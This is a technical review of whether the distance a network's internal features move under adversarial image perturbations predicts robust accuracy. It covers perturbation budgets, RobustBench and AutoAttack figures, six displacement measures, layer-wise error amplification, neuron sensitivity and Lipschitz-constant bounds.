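# Feature-space perturbation norms as predictors of robust accuracy across models

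## Adversarial attacks, robust accuracy and a network's internal features

An image classifier, now almost always a neural network, takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial attack searches for a small change to those values that makes the classifier return a wrong label, even though a person would still label the picture as before. This change is called an adversarial perturbation and written δ, so attacking a picture x produces x + δ. Ordinary networks, trained only on clean pictures, have almost no resistance to such attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, lists one such network tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network labels 94.78% of the test pictures correctly when they are clean and 0.0% under attack.

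A network turns the picture into a series of internal vectors, one per layer, and δ also moves every one of them. It seems reasonable to expect that these vectors move by different distances in networks that withstand attacks and networks that do not, and to hope that the distance could rank networks by robustness.

### Perturbations and budgets

Without a limit on the perturbation δ, an attacker could replace an image of a cat with one of a dog. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size δ may have, as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest absolute value among its entries. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

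Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm therefore lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value by at most 8 steps, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, and the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 instead limits the combined size of the changes, so the attacker can change a single colour value by 127 steps or all 3,072 by about 2.3 steps each.

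These two budgets are standard for CIFAR-10. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) took them from earlier literature, along with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The budgets are small enough that a perturbation within them should never change a picture's true label. *RobustBench* also assumes a "white-box" attacker, who knows the network completely. The norm, the budget and the attacker's knowledge together make up the threat model.

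### Robust accuracy, and why attacks only bound it

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model f classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. For n test inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ:

RA(f, ε) = (1/n) · #{ i : f assigns yᵢ to xᵢ + δ for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

A picture counts against robust accuracy if any δ within the budget makes the model misclassify it. This includes pictures the model gets wrong without an attack, since δ = 0 is allowed. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019) defines robust error as the sum of natural error (the model is wrong without an attack) and boundary error (the model is right, but the picture is within ε of an input that gets another label). The movement of internal vectors under attack can provide information only about boundary error.

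Robust accuracy is hard to compute exactly because the definition requires a correct classification for all δ. Checking every point of a region in 3,072 dimensions is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note, and existing exact methods do not scale to networks of useful size. Evaluators therefore run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly. This count is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where this one failed. Certification methods prove a lower bound, but for most networks it is far too low to be informative. An exception on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is a network trained for provability, whose true robust accuracy lies between the proven 32.24% and the 32.64% measured under attack. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

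The upper bound can be much looser under some attacks than others. Zhang and colleagues ran several attacks on one CIFAR-10 network with the same perturbation budget. Its accuracy was 81.58% under an attack based on the L-BFGS optimiser, 61.38% under DeepFool, 56.61% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent and 56.43% under 1,000 steps. RobustBench now lists their method with the same clean accuracy and a robust accuracy of 53.08%. Two networks therefore can't be ranked fairly if one is tested with the weakest of these attacks and the other with the strongest.

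Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack. It starts from a point close to the clean image and computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the pixels. In the ℓ∞ version, it then moves every colour value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, resets any value outside the perturbation budget to the nearest limit, and repeats the process. Zhang and colleagues use PGD during training, with ten steps of size 0.007 and a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255.

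AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order, each only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the previous attacks. The first two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and maximize different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs and no gradients. Because AutoAttack needs no tuning, two laboratories that run it on the same network should get nearly the same robust accuracy, which is largely why it became the standard for comparisons.

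AutoAttack's robust accuracy is still an upper bound. Some defences make a network's gradients useless to an attacker but leave the network about as vulnerable as before, which is known as gradient masking. Croce and colleagues try to keep such defences off the leaderboard by excluding models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop inside the forward pass, but a few got through. AutoAttack gives 71.28% for one entry built on an existing robust network, but perturbations computed on that network and transferred to the entry lower its accuracy to 64.20%. Another entry falls from 18.50% to 7.40% under more persistent versions of two attacks in AutoAttack.

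### Feature map, head and three ways of training

Most classifiers split naturally in two:

f(x) = W·h(x) + b

The feature map h consists of every layer but the last and turns the picture into an internal vector. The head, here the matrix W and the offset b, turns that vector into one score per class, called a logit. The predicted label is the class with the highest logit. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained small networks on handwritten digits. In these networks, a 784-pixel picture passes through layers of 128 and 64 units before the ten logits, so h(x) is a list of 64 numbers and W is a 10 × 64 matrix.

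Feature displacement, ‖h(x+δ) − h(x)‖, is the distance the perturbation δ moves the feature vector h(x). The logits are Wh(x) + b, and subtracting the clean logits from the attacked ones cancels b, so the logits change by exactly W(h(x+δ) − h(x)). An attack can therefore change the predicted label only by moving the features, which the head maps to logits.

Researchers mostly compare models trained with one of three objectives. L denotes the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is small when the model assigns high probability to the correct class.

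Standard training: minimise the average of L(f(x), y)

Adversarial training: minimise the average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x+δ), y)

TRADES: minimise the average of L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x+δ))

Standard training uses only clean images. Adversarial training replaces each image with the worst version that an attack, typically PGD, can find against the current network, and trains the network to label that version correctly. TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, keeps the ordinary loss on clean images and adds a penalty, which does not involve the label y, for differences between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images. The penalty's weight, 1/λ, controls the balance between clean and robust accuracy. On a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 26.53% to 50.64%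 and reduced clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%.

Each of the three objectives constrains h only through the logits, and many combinations of feature map and head can satisfy the same constraint.

### Where robust accuracy stands now

The CIFAR-10 board of RobustBench had 99 entries in April 2026. Four of them show the range at 8/255:

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
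| Standard | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training (2018) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES (2019) | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial training with 300 million synthetic images (2024) | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, averaged the 98 entries other than the standard network and found means of 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. For the 30 robust ImageNet models at 4/255, the means are 73.12% clean and 46.69% robust, and the best entry reaches 62.12% robust accuracy. These figures are current, but the newest models on any of these leaderboards date from 2024. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, included weaker ImageNet models. They ran AutoAttack on ten models with 1,000 images each and measured robust accuracies from 27.7% to 53.9%.

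The 62.12% on ImageNet may be too high. It belongs to *MeanSparse* (2024), a method by Amini and colleagues that inserts operators into an adversarially trained network to reduce the variation of its features around their mean. This is meant to damp the perturbation as it passes through the network, with little other harm. MeanSparse raised scores under AutoAttack, but on CIFAR-10, attacks that get around the operator lower its two entries from 75.28% to 73.10% and from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the 73.71% and 71.07% of the unmodified networks. RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard shows the same pattern, with 42.25% for the network with the operator and 42.66% without it. Whether the ImageNet gain would survive such attacks is unknown, but these three results give reason for doubt. They also suggest that reducing feature variation does not necessarily make a classifier more robust.

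### The question

Two models can be compared by how far their features move, on average over the same test images, under perturbations measured in the same norm and limited to the same budget ε. The question is whether the model whose features move less has the higher robust accuracy. For more than two models, the question is whether ranking them from smallest to largest average displacement gives roughly the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest robust accuracy.

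"More robust" is only meaningful for a fixed norm and budget. Scionis and colleagues tested two ResNet-18 networks from the same research group, one trained against ℓ∞ attacks and the other against ℓ2 attacks. The ℓ∞-trained network had higher robust accuracy at the standard ℓ∞ budget (57.6% vs. 44.1%) but lower at the standard ℓ2 budget (65.7% vs. 77.1%). Changing the budget ε alone can also reorder models. When they varied the ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places in the ranking.

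A smaller feature displacement cannot predict higher robust accuracy for every possible network. A network whose features are the same for every input has a displacement of zero, but its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 10%, because each class makes up a tenth of the test set. It remains open whether the prediction holds always, or often enough to be useful, among the models that people train.

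Predicting robust accuracy from feature displacement would be useful because displacement needs no labels, so one could compute it on unlabelled images from the setting where a model will be used. Displacement is also continuous, whereas robust accuracy records only whether each image is still classified correctly under attack. On 1,000 images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, more than the gap between many neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Ismalej and colleagues give a related reason for measuring representations alongside accuracy, which is that accuracy shows only that an input has crossed a decision boundary, while displacement also shows how far the representation shifted. Their evidence comes from small networks and single-step attacks. Since h can be the part of the network up to any chosen layer, measuring displacement could also help locate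 the layer where a small disturbance becomes a large one.

Saving computation is another motive, though a less certain one. In the tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack under ℓ∞ needed up to 6,691 forward and backward passes per picture. The most robust models needed the most passes because so many pictures survive to the later attacks. A score that took little computation and ranked models nearly correctly would let a developer discard weak candidates early. *Auto-ART* (2026) offers some evidence that such scores can exist, though from only ten leaderboard models. A score called RDI ordered them much as AutoAttack did, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.82 (about 41 of the 45 pairs in the same order), and sped up this pre-screening by a median factor of 30. Feature displacement would not necessarily bring the same saving, because finding the perturbation that moves the features furthest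 is itself a search, and a weak search will understate the movement just as a weak attack overstates robust accuracy.

A similar but separate question is whether, within a single model, the test images whose features move furthest are the ones it misclassifies. That comparison keeps the feature map and the head fixed and varies only the image. Between two models, the feature map and the head also differ, as does the scale of distances under h. Displacement could therefore identify the vulnerable images within each model without showing which model has lower robust accuracy.

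## How the movement of features under attack is measured

Researchers can use different quantities to measure how far a network's features move under attack. They may report the feature displacement ‖h(x+δ) − h(x)‖, divide it by the length of the clean feature vector h(x), or report the angle between the clean and attacked vectors. They also have to choose a layer, a norm, a set of images and an attack. Any of these choices can change which of two networks appears to have the steadier features.

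### Six formulas for one movement

Write h for the clean feature vector, h′ for the vector after the attack and d for the number of features.

Absolute displacement: ‖h′ − h‖

Relative displacement: ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

Distortion after batch normalisation: (1/d) · Σⱼ (zⱼ′ − zⱼ)², where zⱼ = (hⱼ − μⱼ)/sⱼ

Neuron sensitivity, averaged over neurons: (1/d) · Σⱼ |hⱼ′ − hⱼ|

Sensitivity ratio, averaged over neurons: (1/d) · Σⱼ |hⱼ′ − hⱼ| / |hⱼ|

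Angle: arccos( h·h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖) )

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) computed relative displacement with the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values. In *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis framework*, Khalooei, Homayounpour and Amirmazlaghani (2022) used the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared values in a layer's output.

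A batch normalisation layer subtracts each feature's mean μⱼ over a batch of images, then divides by the feature's standard deviation sⱼ. Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training*, measured squared changes in the output of such layers so that a feature's scale could not influence the result.

The two neuron measures come from *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), a different group from the one that introduced TRADES. They define a neuron as a whole channel of a convolutional layer, which is the outputs of one filter at every position in the image. They replace |hⱼ′ − hⱼ| with the ℓ1 norm of the difference over those positions, which the plain version divides by the number of positions, and average over images.

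The measures can conflict even for a vector with only three features. Let h = (8, 4, 1), which has length 9, with feature standard deviations of 4, 1 and 0.5 over the test images. Attack A moves h to (6, 5, 3), and attack B moves it to (12, 6, 1.5).

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B | Larger under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute displacement (ℓ2) | 3.00 | 4.50 | B |
| Relative displacement (ℓ2) | 0.33 | 0.50 | B |
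| Distortion after batch normalisation | 5.75 | 2.00 | A |
| Neuron sensitivity | 1.67 | 2.17 | B |
| Sensitivity ratio | 0.83 | 0.50 | A |
| Angle | 19.5° | 0° | A |

Attack A changes the features by −2, 1 and 2. The first and third changes count equally towards the absolute displacement. After normalisation, the third feature changes by 4 standard deviations and the first by half of one, so the third contributes 16 of the 17.25 in the sum of squares. The third feature also dominates the sensitivity ratio, because it started at 1 and moved by 2.

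Attack B multiplies every feature by 1.5, which lengthens the vector without changing its direction. A linear head with no offset would multiply every logit by 1.5 and return the same label. B is nevertheless the larger movement by three of the six measures. The angle is zero, but a zero angle guarantees an unchanged label only if the head has no offset.

Ismalej and colleagues instead divide the mean displacement by the median distance between clean points in the same network, arguing that raw distances are not comparable across networks. This denominator has an advantage over ‖h‖ because it does not depend on where the origin lies. In the example, adding 10 to every feature would cut the relative displacement under attack A from 0.33 to 0.12, even though the head's offset could undo the shift and all distances between points would stay the same. However, Ismalej and colleagues compute their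 measure after compressing the features to three coordinates with M-PHATE, a dimension-reduction method, so it describes movement in the compressed space rather than in the features that reach the head.

Work on detecting attacks also uses cosines, but often to measure something other than how far an attack moves an image's features. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) compares an image's features at each layer with the average features of a class. This measures how close the image's features are to the class centre, and they can move a long way without getting any further from it.

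### Layer, norm and images

The choice of layer matters because a displacement in the middle of a network can shrink or grow before it reaches the head. Ismalej and colleagues measure at the penultimate layer, whose output is the head's input. Khalooei and colleagues computed relative displacement at every layer with weights and looked for layers well above the average. In four networks with standard training, they singled out layer 2 (counting from 0) in a small fully connected network, layer 0 in a small convolutional one, and layer 1 in both a VGG-19 and a WideResNet. The most vulnerable layer can therefore differ between architectures, and comparing two networks at a fixed depth may measure only one of them at its peak displacement.

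The choice of norm determines whether many small changes give a larger displacement than one large change. Attack A has a displacement of 5 in the ℓ1 norm, 3 in the ℓ2 norm and 2 in the ℓ∞ norm. An attack that moved a single feature by 3 would have the same displacement in ℓ2, a smaller one in ℓ1 and a larger one in ℓ∞. The ℓ2 displacement also depends on the network's width. If every feature moves by 0.1, it is 0.8 in a network with 64 features and 3.2 in one with 1,024, while the average change per neuron is 0.1 in both.

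Robust accuracy uses the worst perturbation for each image and then averages over images, so a displacement measure meant to predict it should do the same. Taking the maximum over images as well would let one unusual image determine the network's score. Relative measures divide displacement by the length of the clean feature vector, so the result also depends on whether the division comes before or after averaging. Suppose the features of two images both move by 1, from clean vectors of length 1 and 9. Averaging the two ratios gives 0.56, but dividing the average displacement by the average length gives 0.20.

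Some studies exclude images that the network misclassifies without an attack. Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, did this to separate ordinary mistakes from the effects of the attack. The rule is sensible for one network, but it gives different networks different test sets. The TRADES network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard misclassifies more clean images than the standard one, so its average would exclude more of the difficult images. Using only images that both networks classify correctly avoids this problem. Averaging over all images can also mislead, because AutoAttack skips those already misclassified and leaves them with a displacement of zero.

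### What the attack maximises

Most studies take the perturbation δ from an attack on the classification loss and then read off how far the features moved. The largest displacement within the budget is a different quantity:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖h(x+δ) − h(x)‖

Cross-entropy loss depends on the features only through the differences between logits. In the small networks of Ismalej and colleagues, 64 features feed ten logits, whose differences depend on at most nine combinations of features. At least 55 of the 64 feature dimensions therefore have no effect on the loss, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the features has no component in those directions.

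An attack on the loss can greatly underestimate how far the features can move. Suppose changing the image in one direction moves the features by 1 unit and lowers the correct class's logit, while an equally large change in another direction moves them by 5 units without affecting any logit. The attack uses its whole perturbation budget in the first direction, so the measured displacement is 1, although 5 was possible.

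One can attack the features directly. Khalooei and colleagues describe an earlier method by Sabour and others, which searches within ε of a source image for an image whose features at layer k are as close as possible to those of a guide image. To find the largest displacement, one would instead run PGD to maximise the distance from the clean features. This search must start from a random point because the gradient of the squared distance is zero at the clean image (δ = 0). It needs no labels, unlike an attack on the loss, which needs the true label or the network's predicted class as a substitute.

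The larger number is not necessarily the better predictor. None of the 5 units in the example would ever cause an error. The displacement found by attacking the loss is closer to the movement that reduces accuracy, but it depends on the head as well as the feature map.

The measured movement also depends on the attack's strength and stopping rule. In all their experiments, Khalooei and colleagues found much higher relative displacement under PGD than under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step in the direction of the gradient's sign. Coppola and Lee attacked one ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 in three ways. Accuracy on previously correct images fell to 0.00% under Auto-PGD, 0.37% under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 1.86% under HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's outputs. These accuracies are similar, but the disturbances in the first layer had very different effects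 on the logits. The channels responsible were largely the same for all three attacks. Within this network, the choice of attack changed the size of the effect much more than the order of the channels, but the order of several networks may not be as stable.

### Error amplification from layer to layer

Li and colleagues reported an "error amplification effect", in which a small disturbance at the input becomes large in the later layers. They took the idea from Liao and colleagues, who had come across it while trying to clean attacked ImageNet pictures before passing them to an Inception v3 network.

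Liao and colleagues tested a denoiser on attacks with a budget of 16/255 against networks including Inception v3. It reduced the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy fell slightly, from 14.4% to 13.8%. A cruder denoiser left an error of 0.0360 but reached 36.7% accuracy. To explain this, they computed relative displacement at each layer, averaged over 30 attacked images. The small error left after denoising produced a displacement that grew from layer to layer and ended close to that of the untreated attack. The displacement caused by Gaussian noise ended much lower.

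They then trained a denoiser to match the clean picture's logits instead of its pixels. Its output had more pixel noise than the attacked pictures, but the displacement at the final layer was close to that of random noise, and accuracy rose to 69.2%. With a single fixed classifier, accuracy thus tracked displacement near the output rather than pixel distance. The attacks were not designed to counter the denoiser, so the 69.2% is not a robust accuracy in the sense used on leaderboards.

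Li and colleagues used the same measurement to compare networks. On each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits), they trained one network in the standard way and one adversarially against FGSM. They then attacked all four networks with PGD and averaged the distortion in every normalisation layer. Distortion grew with depth in these networks too, and adversarial training reduced it slightly. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 2.56% for the standard network and 10.43% for the adversarially trained one. The choice of PGD was important because the adversarially trained network kept an accuracy of 85.26% under FGSM and would have looked almost immune.

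*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives a bound for the growth at one layer of a ReLU network. A ReLU replaces negative values with zero. If Δₗ is the shift in the activations at layer l and Wₗ the layer's weight matrix, then

‖Δₗ‖₂ ≤ σ(Wₗ) · ‖Δₗ₋₁‖₂

where σ(Wₗ) is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. A factor below 1 guarantees that the shift shrinks. A factor above 1 only permits growth, and whether growth occurs depends on the direction of the shift. *DeepDefense* (2025) likewise multiplies the gains of successive layers, using an approximation that holds for small perturbations.

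Much of the difference in how attacks and noise grow through a network comes from their direction. *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) compared FGSM perturbations that had changed the label with random perturbations of the same size, and the adversarial ones grew faster. In the network's third stage, the random perturbations shrank, while the adversarial ones grew sharply towards the end, even though few directions still allowed growth. The adversarial perturbations had become closely aligned with the direction that the stage's final unit stretches most.

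Feature movement under attack probably does not grow steadily with depth. Across 12 combinations of dataset and model, *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) found that the largest jump between two layers often accounted for most of the total amplification. Features can also become less stable with depth when there is no attack. In a ResNet-18, *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) found that the share of features with a small response relative to the change in the input fell steeply in the deeper layers under Gaussian noise and under artificial fog. A rise in feature movement with depth is therefore weak evidence about robustness to attacks unless one also measures the rise under random noise.

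### Neuron sensitivity in standard and adversarially trained networks

Zhang, Liu and colleagues made the most detailed of the early comparisons. They trained two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, one with standard training and one on an equal mix of clean images and PGD attacks at 8/255. The standard network's accuracy was 91.1% on clean images and 0.1% under PGD at 8/255, while the adversarially trained network's was 85.1% and 37.2%. Neuron sensitivity was lower after adversarial training in the layers they compared, and they found the same with an Inception-V3 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes.

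Their sensitivity ratios for the last layers of the VGG-16 networks show how much the choices matter:

| Layer | Standard, ε = 1/255 | Adversarial, ε = 1/255 | Standard, ε = 8/255 | Adversarial, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 10 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 1.18 | 0.42 |
| Convolution 12 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 1.54 | 0.89 |
| ReLU 12 | 5.43 | 0.48 | 20.59 | 4.05 |
| Convolution 13 | 1.08 | 0.11 | 1.88 | 0.66 |
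| ReLU 13 | 7.36 | 0.82 | 15.83 | 8.24 |

The adversarially trained network has the lower ratio in every row, but the gap depends on the budget. At convolution 13, the standard network's ratio is about ten times the adversarially trained network's at 1/255 and less than three times at 8/255. The standard network's features already move by more than their own size at the smallest budget, and larger budgets add relatively little. Comparing displacement at a large budget can therefore understate the difference between two networks.

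The ratios also jump at each ReLU, from which Zhang, Liu and colleagues concluded that ReLU layers produce the amplification. This is doubtful, because replacing negative values with zero can't increase the distance between two numbers. Unless another layer intervenes, absolute displacement can only fall or stay the same at a ReLU. The ratio can still rise because its denominator, the size of the clean features, often falls proportionally more. For example, if an attack moves a channel's two values from (−2, 0.1) to (1, 0.1), the displacement before the ReLU is 3 and the ratio is 3/2.1, or 1.4. After the ReLU, the clean values are (0, 0.1), the displacement is 1, and the ratio is 10. Channels that are almost zero on the clean image may also explain why the standard network's ratio at ReLU 12 moves up and down between 17 and 21 as the budget grows from 2/255 to 8/255. Comparing the standard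 network's ratio before the last ReLU (1.88) with the adversarially trained network's ratio after it (8.24) would rank the two networks in the wrong order.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also asked whether the neurons that move most are the ones that cause the error. In the standard VGG-16, they ranked the neurons just before the head by sensitivity and by contribution to the wrong class's score. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.43 over the ten classes. Neurons that move more tend to contribute more to the error, but much of the movement is in neurons that contribute little.

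In all of these results, features move less in robust networks than in standard ones. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports a similar contrast in networks used as models of the brain: sensitivity rises steeply at tiny perturbations in standard networks and more slowly in robustified ones. But a network with a robust accuracy of 0.1% is easy to tell from one with 37.2%, and even a useless measure would put two networks in the right order half the time. Ranking robust networks is harder because their features have all been steadied to some degree and their robust accuracies may differ by only a few percentage points.

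### Perturbations injected into the activations

In all these measurements the attacker changes the picture and the network determines how far the features move. In another line of work researchers change the activations directly. With g for the part of the network that follows h, the two kinds of attack are:

Attack on the input: g(h(x + δ)), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Attack on the activations: g(h(x) + η), with ‖η‖ ≤ ρ

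Here η is the injected change and ρ is a limit that the researcher sets. Latent adversarial training trains a model to withstand η. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues applied it to language models in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024). They used PGD to find changes with a bounded ℓ2 norm at several layers, and chose a separate limit for each layer by trying different values. Earlier papers applied the idea to image networks. *Regularizing deep networks using efficient layerwise adversarial training* (2017) perturbed intermediate activations with gradients saved from the previous batch. *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) added perturbations in the hidden layers and found that those in shallow layers reduced accuracy more than those in deep ones.

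The experimenter sets the norm of η, so it does not measure how far a perturbed image would move the features. A model may tolerate large changes injected into its features and still fail if a tiny change to the image moves them further. An injected change may also produce activations that no image within the perturbation budget could cause.

Coppola and Lee's experiments fall between the two. They attacked the picture, then replaced only some channels of the clean first-layer activations with the attacked ones. In the ResNet-20, replacing certain sets of 3 of the 16 channels lowered accuracy by more than 90 points, while most other sets of 3 had little effect. Every replacement channel comes from a real attack, but the mixture of clean and attacked channels may not correspond to any picture.

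The term "neuron sensitivity" itself has both meanings. Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, defined it as the smallest change injected into one neuron's output that makes the network misclassify the input. For neuron i just before the head, correct class y and another class k, it has a closed form:

Δ(i, x) = (score of y − score of k) / (W[i, k] − W[i, y])

If the correct class y leads class k by 3 points and the neuron's weight for k exceeds its weight for y by 0.5, the neuron's output has to rise by 6 for k to draw level. A neuron with a high Δ is hard to exploit, whereas a high value on the measure used by Zhang, Liu and colleagues means that the neuron moves a lot.

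The two meanings also lead to different findings about adversarial training. Suri and Evans compared VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10. PGD at 8/255 succeeded on 99.9% of inputs against the standard network and 50.7% against the one trained on ℓ∞ attacks, yet the scaled distributions of Δ were similar. Zhang, Liu and colleagues had found that neurons moved clearly less after adversarial training. Together, the results suggest that adversarial training works more by reducing how far features move than by increasing how far a single neuron can move before the label changes, though the comparison calls for caution because the architectures differed.

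## What a Lipschitz constant says about that movement

Displacement and neuron sensitivity measure how far features moved under a particular attack. A Lipschitz constant limits how far they can move under any perturbation, per unit of change in the input. Many researchers therefore expect networks with small constants to be more robust. Whether that holds depends on which constant they mean and whether they computed an upper or a lower bound on it.

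### Global, local and empirical constants

For two different inputs u and v, the ratio ‖h(u) − h(v)‖ / ‖u − v‖ compares the change in the features with the change in the input. A Lipschitz constant is the smallest number that this ratio never exceeds over some set of pairs:

Global constant: all pairs u, v

Local constant at x with radius ε: all pairs u, v within ε of x

Empirical constant: the pairs x, x + δ that an attack finds near test images x

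A local constant can't exceed the global one, because it covers fewer pairs. For the same reason, the ratio an attack finds within ε of an image can't exceed the local constant there.

The norm for inputs and the norm for features may differ, and the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines a separate constant for each pair of norms. This matters because much of the work on estimating constants uses the ℓ2 norm for both, while the most common leaderboard budgets are in ℓ∞. If an attack changes every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. An ℓ2 constant of 10 therefore allows the features to move by up to 17.4 under the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but only up to 5 under the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

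The limit on displacement follows directly from the definition. Set u = x + δ and v = x, so that the ratio is at most L, and multiply both sides by ‖δ‖:

‖h(x+δ) − h(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖ ≤ L · ε

The local constant at x with radius ε is enough here, since x and x + δ both lie within ε of x.

The inequality gives an upper limit on displacement when L is known, but only a lower limit on L when displacement is known. If an attack with ‖δ‖ = 0.5 moves the features by 2, the local constant is at least 4, but it could be 40 or 4,000. A small measured displacement does not prove that L is small, partly because the attack may have missed a worse perturbation.

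Even a perfect attack would not close the gap between the measured displacement and the Lipschitz bound. If a feature zigzags between 0 and 0.1 with a slope of 100 as the input changes, no perturbation can move it by more than 0.1. Its local constant is still 100, so the inequality allows a displacement of 50 within a radius of 0.5. The constant measures the steepest slope anywhere in the region, but an attack can change the label only through how far the features end up from where they started.

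Comparing two networks by their Lipschitz constants therefore requires both upper and lower bounds. Suppose network A has a proven upper bound of 20 and an attack on it finds a ratio of 5, which is a lower bound, while network B has an upper bound of 60 and a ratio of 12. Both of A's bounds are smaller, but A's true constant could still be 19 and B's 13. An upper bound for A below B's ratio of 12 would prove that A's constant is smaller.

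### How the constants of layers multiply

If a function g follows h, then g can enlarge a difference in features by at most its own constant, and h can enlarge a difference in inputs by at most its own:

‖g(h(u)) − g(h(v))‖ ≤ L_g · ‖h(u) − h(v)‖ ≤ L_g · L_h · ‖u − v‖

The product of the layers' constants is thus an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. In the ℓ2 norm, the constant of a weight matrix is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, and the constant of a ReLU is 1. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so by the rule for sums that Luo and colleagues give, its constant is at most 1 plus that of the block. Ten residual blocks whose inner layers each have a constant of 1 could therefore have a bound of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

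The product can be far above the true constant because successive layers may stretch different directions. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two outputs:

W₁ = diag(10, 0.1), W₂ = diag(0.1, 10)

The first layer multiplies the first input by 10 and the second by 0.1. After the ReLU, the second layer multiplies the first value by 0.1 and the second by 10, so the outputs are max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂). The network's true Lipschitz constant is 1, but each matrix has a spectral norm of 10, so the product of the norms is 100.

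In the same network, a local constant can differ from the global one. Within a radius of 1 around the input (−3, −2), both ReLUs stay at zero and the output does not change, so the local constant there is 0.

Errors in the constants of activation functions also multiply across layers. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier work gave the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation, a constant of 1, when the correct value is 1/4. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, this correction lowers the product of the constants by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million.

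Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, measured how quickly the product of the layers' spectral norms becomes a loose bound as depth increases. They generated random ReLU networks whose weight matrices had spectral norms between 0.8 and 2.5. With 40 neurons per layer, going from 5 layers to 20 raised the product from 24.3 to 5,187, while the upper bound proved by a tighter method went from 3.8 to 3.2. The product therefore rose more than two hundredfold even though the true Lipschitz constant was at most 3.8 at both depths.

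### Estimators and their guarantees

Computing the exact constant of a neural network is NP-hard, so researchers estimate it. The estimators differ in the inputs they cover and in the side from which they bound the constant:

| Estimator | Inputs covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | All | Upper bound, often extremely loose |
| Semidefinite program (LipSDP) | All | Upper bound, much tighter |
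| ECLipsE-Gen-Local | A ball around one input | Upper bound within the ball |
| Norm of the derivatives at one input | That input | Lower bound |
| Attack (empirical constant) | A ball around each test image | Lower bound |
| CLEVER | A ball around one input | None |

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, improves on the product by considering all the layers together. Compare two inputs as they pass through the network. At a given neuron, let a be the difference between the two values entering the activation function and b the difference between the two values leaving it. A ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1, so b lies between 0 and a, which means that b² ≤ ab. LipSDP gives each neuron a weight λ ≥ 0 and looks for weights such that

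‖Δx‖² − F · ‖Δy‖² + Σ λ(b² − ab) ≥ 0

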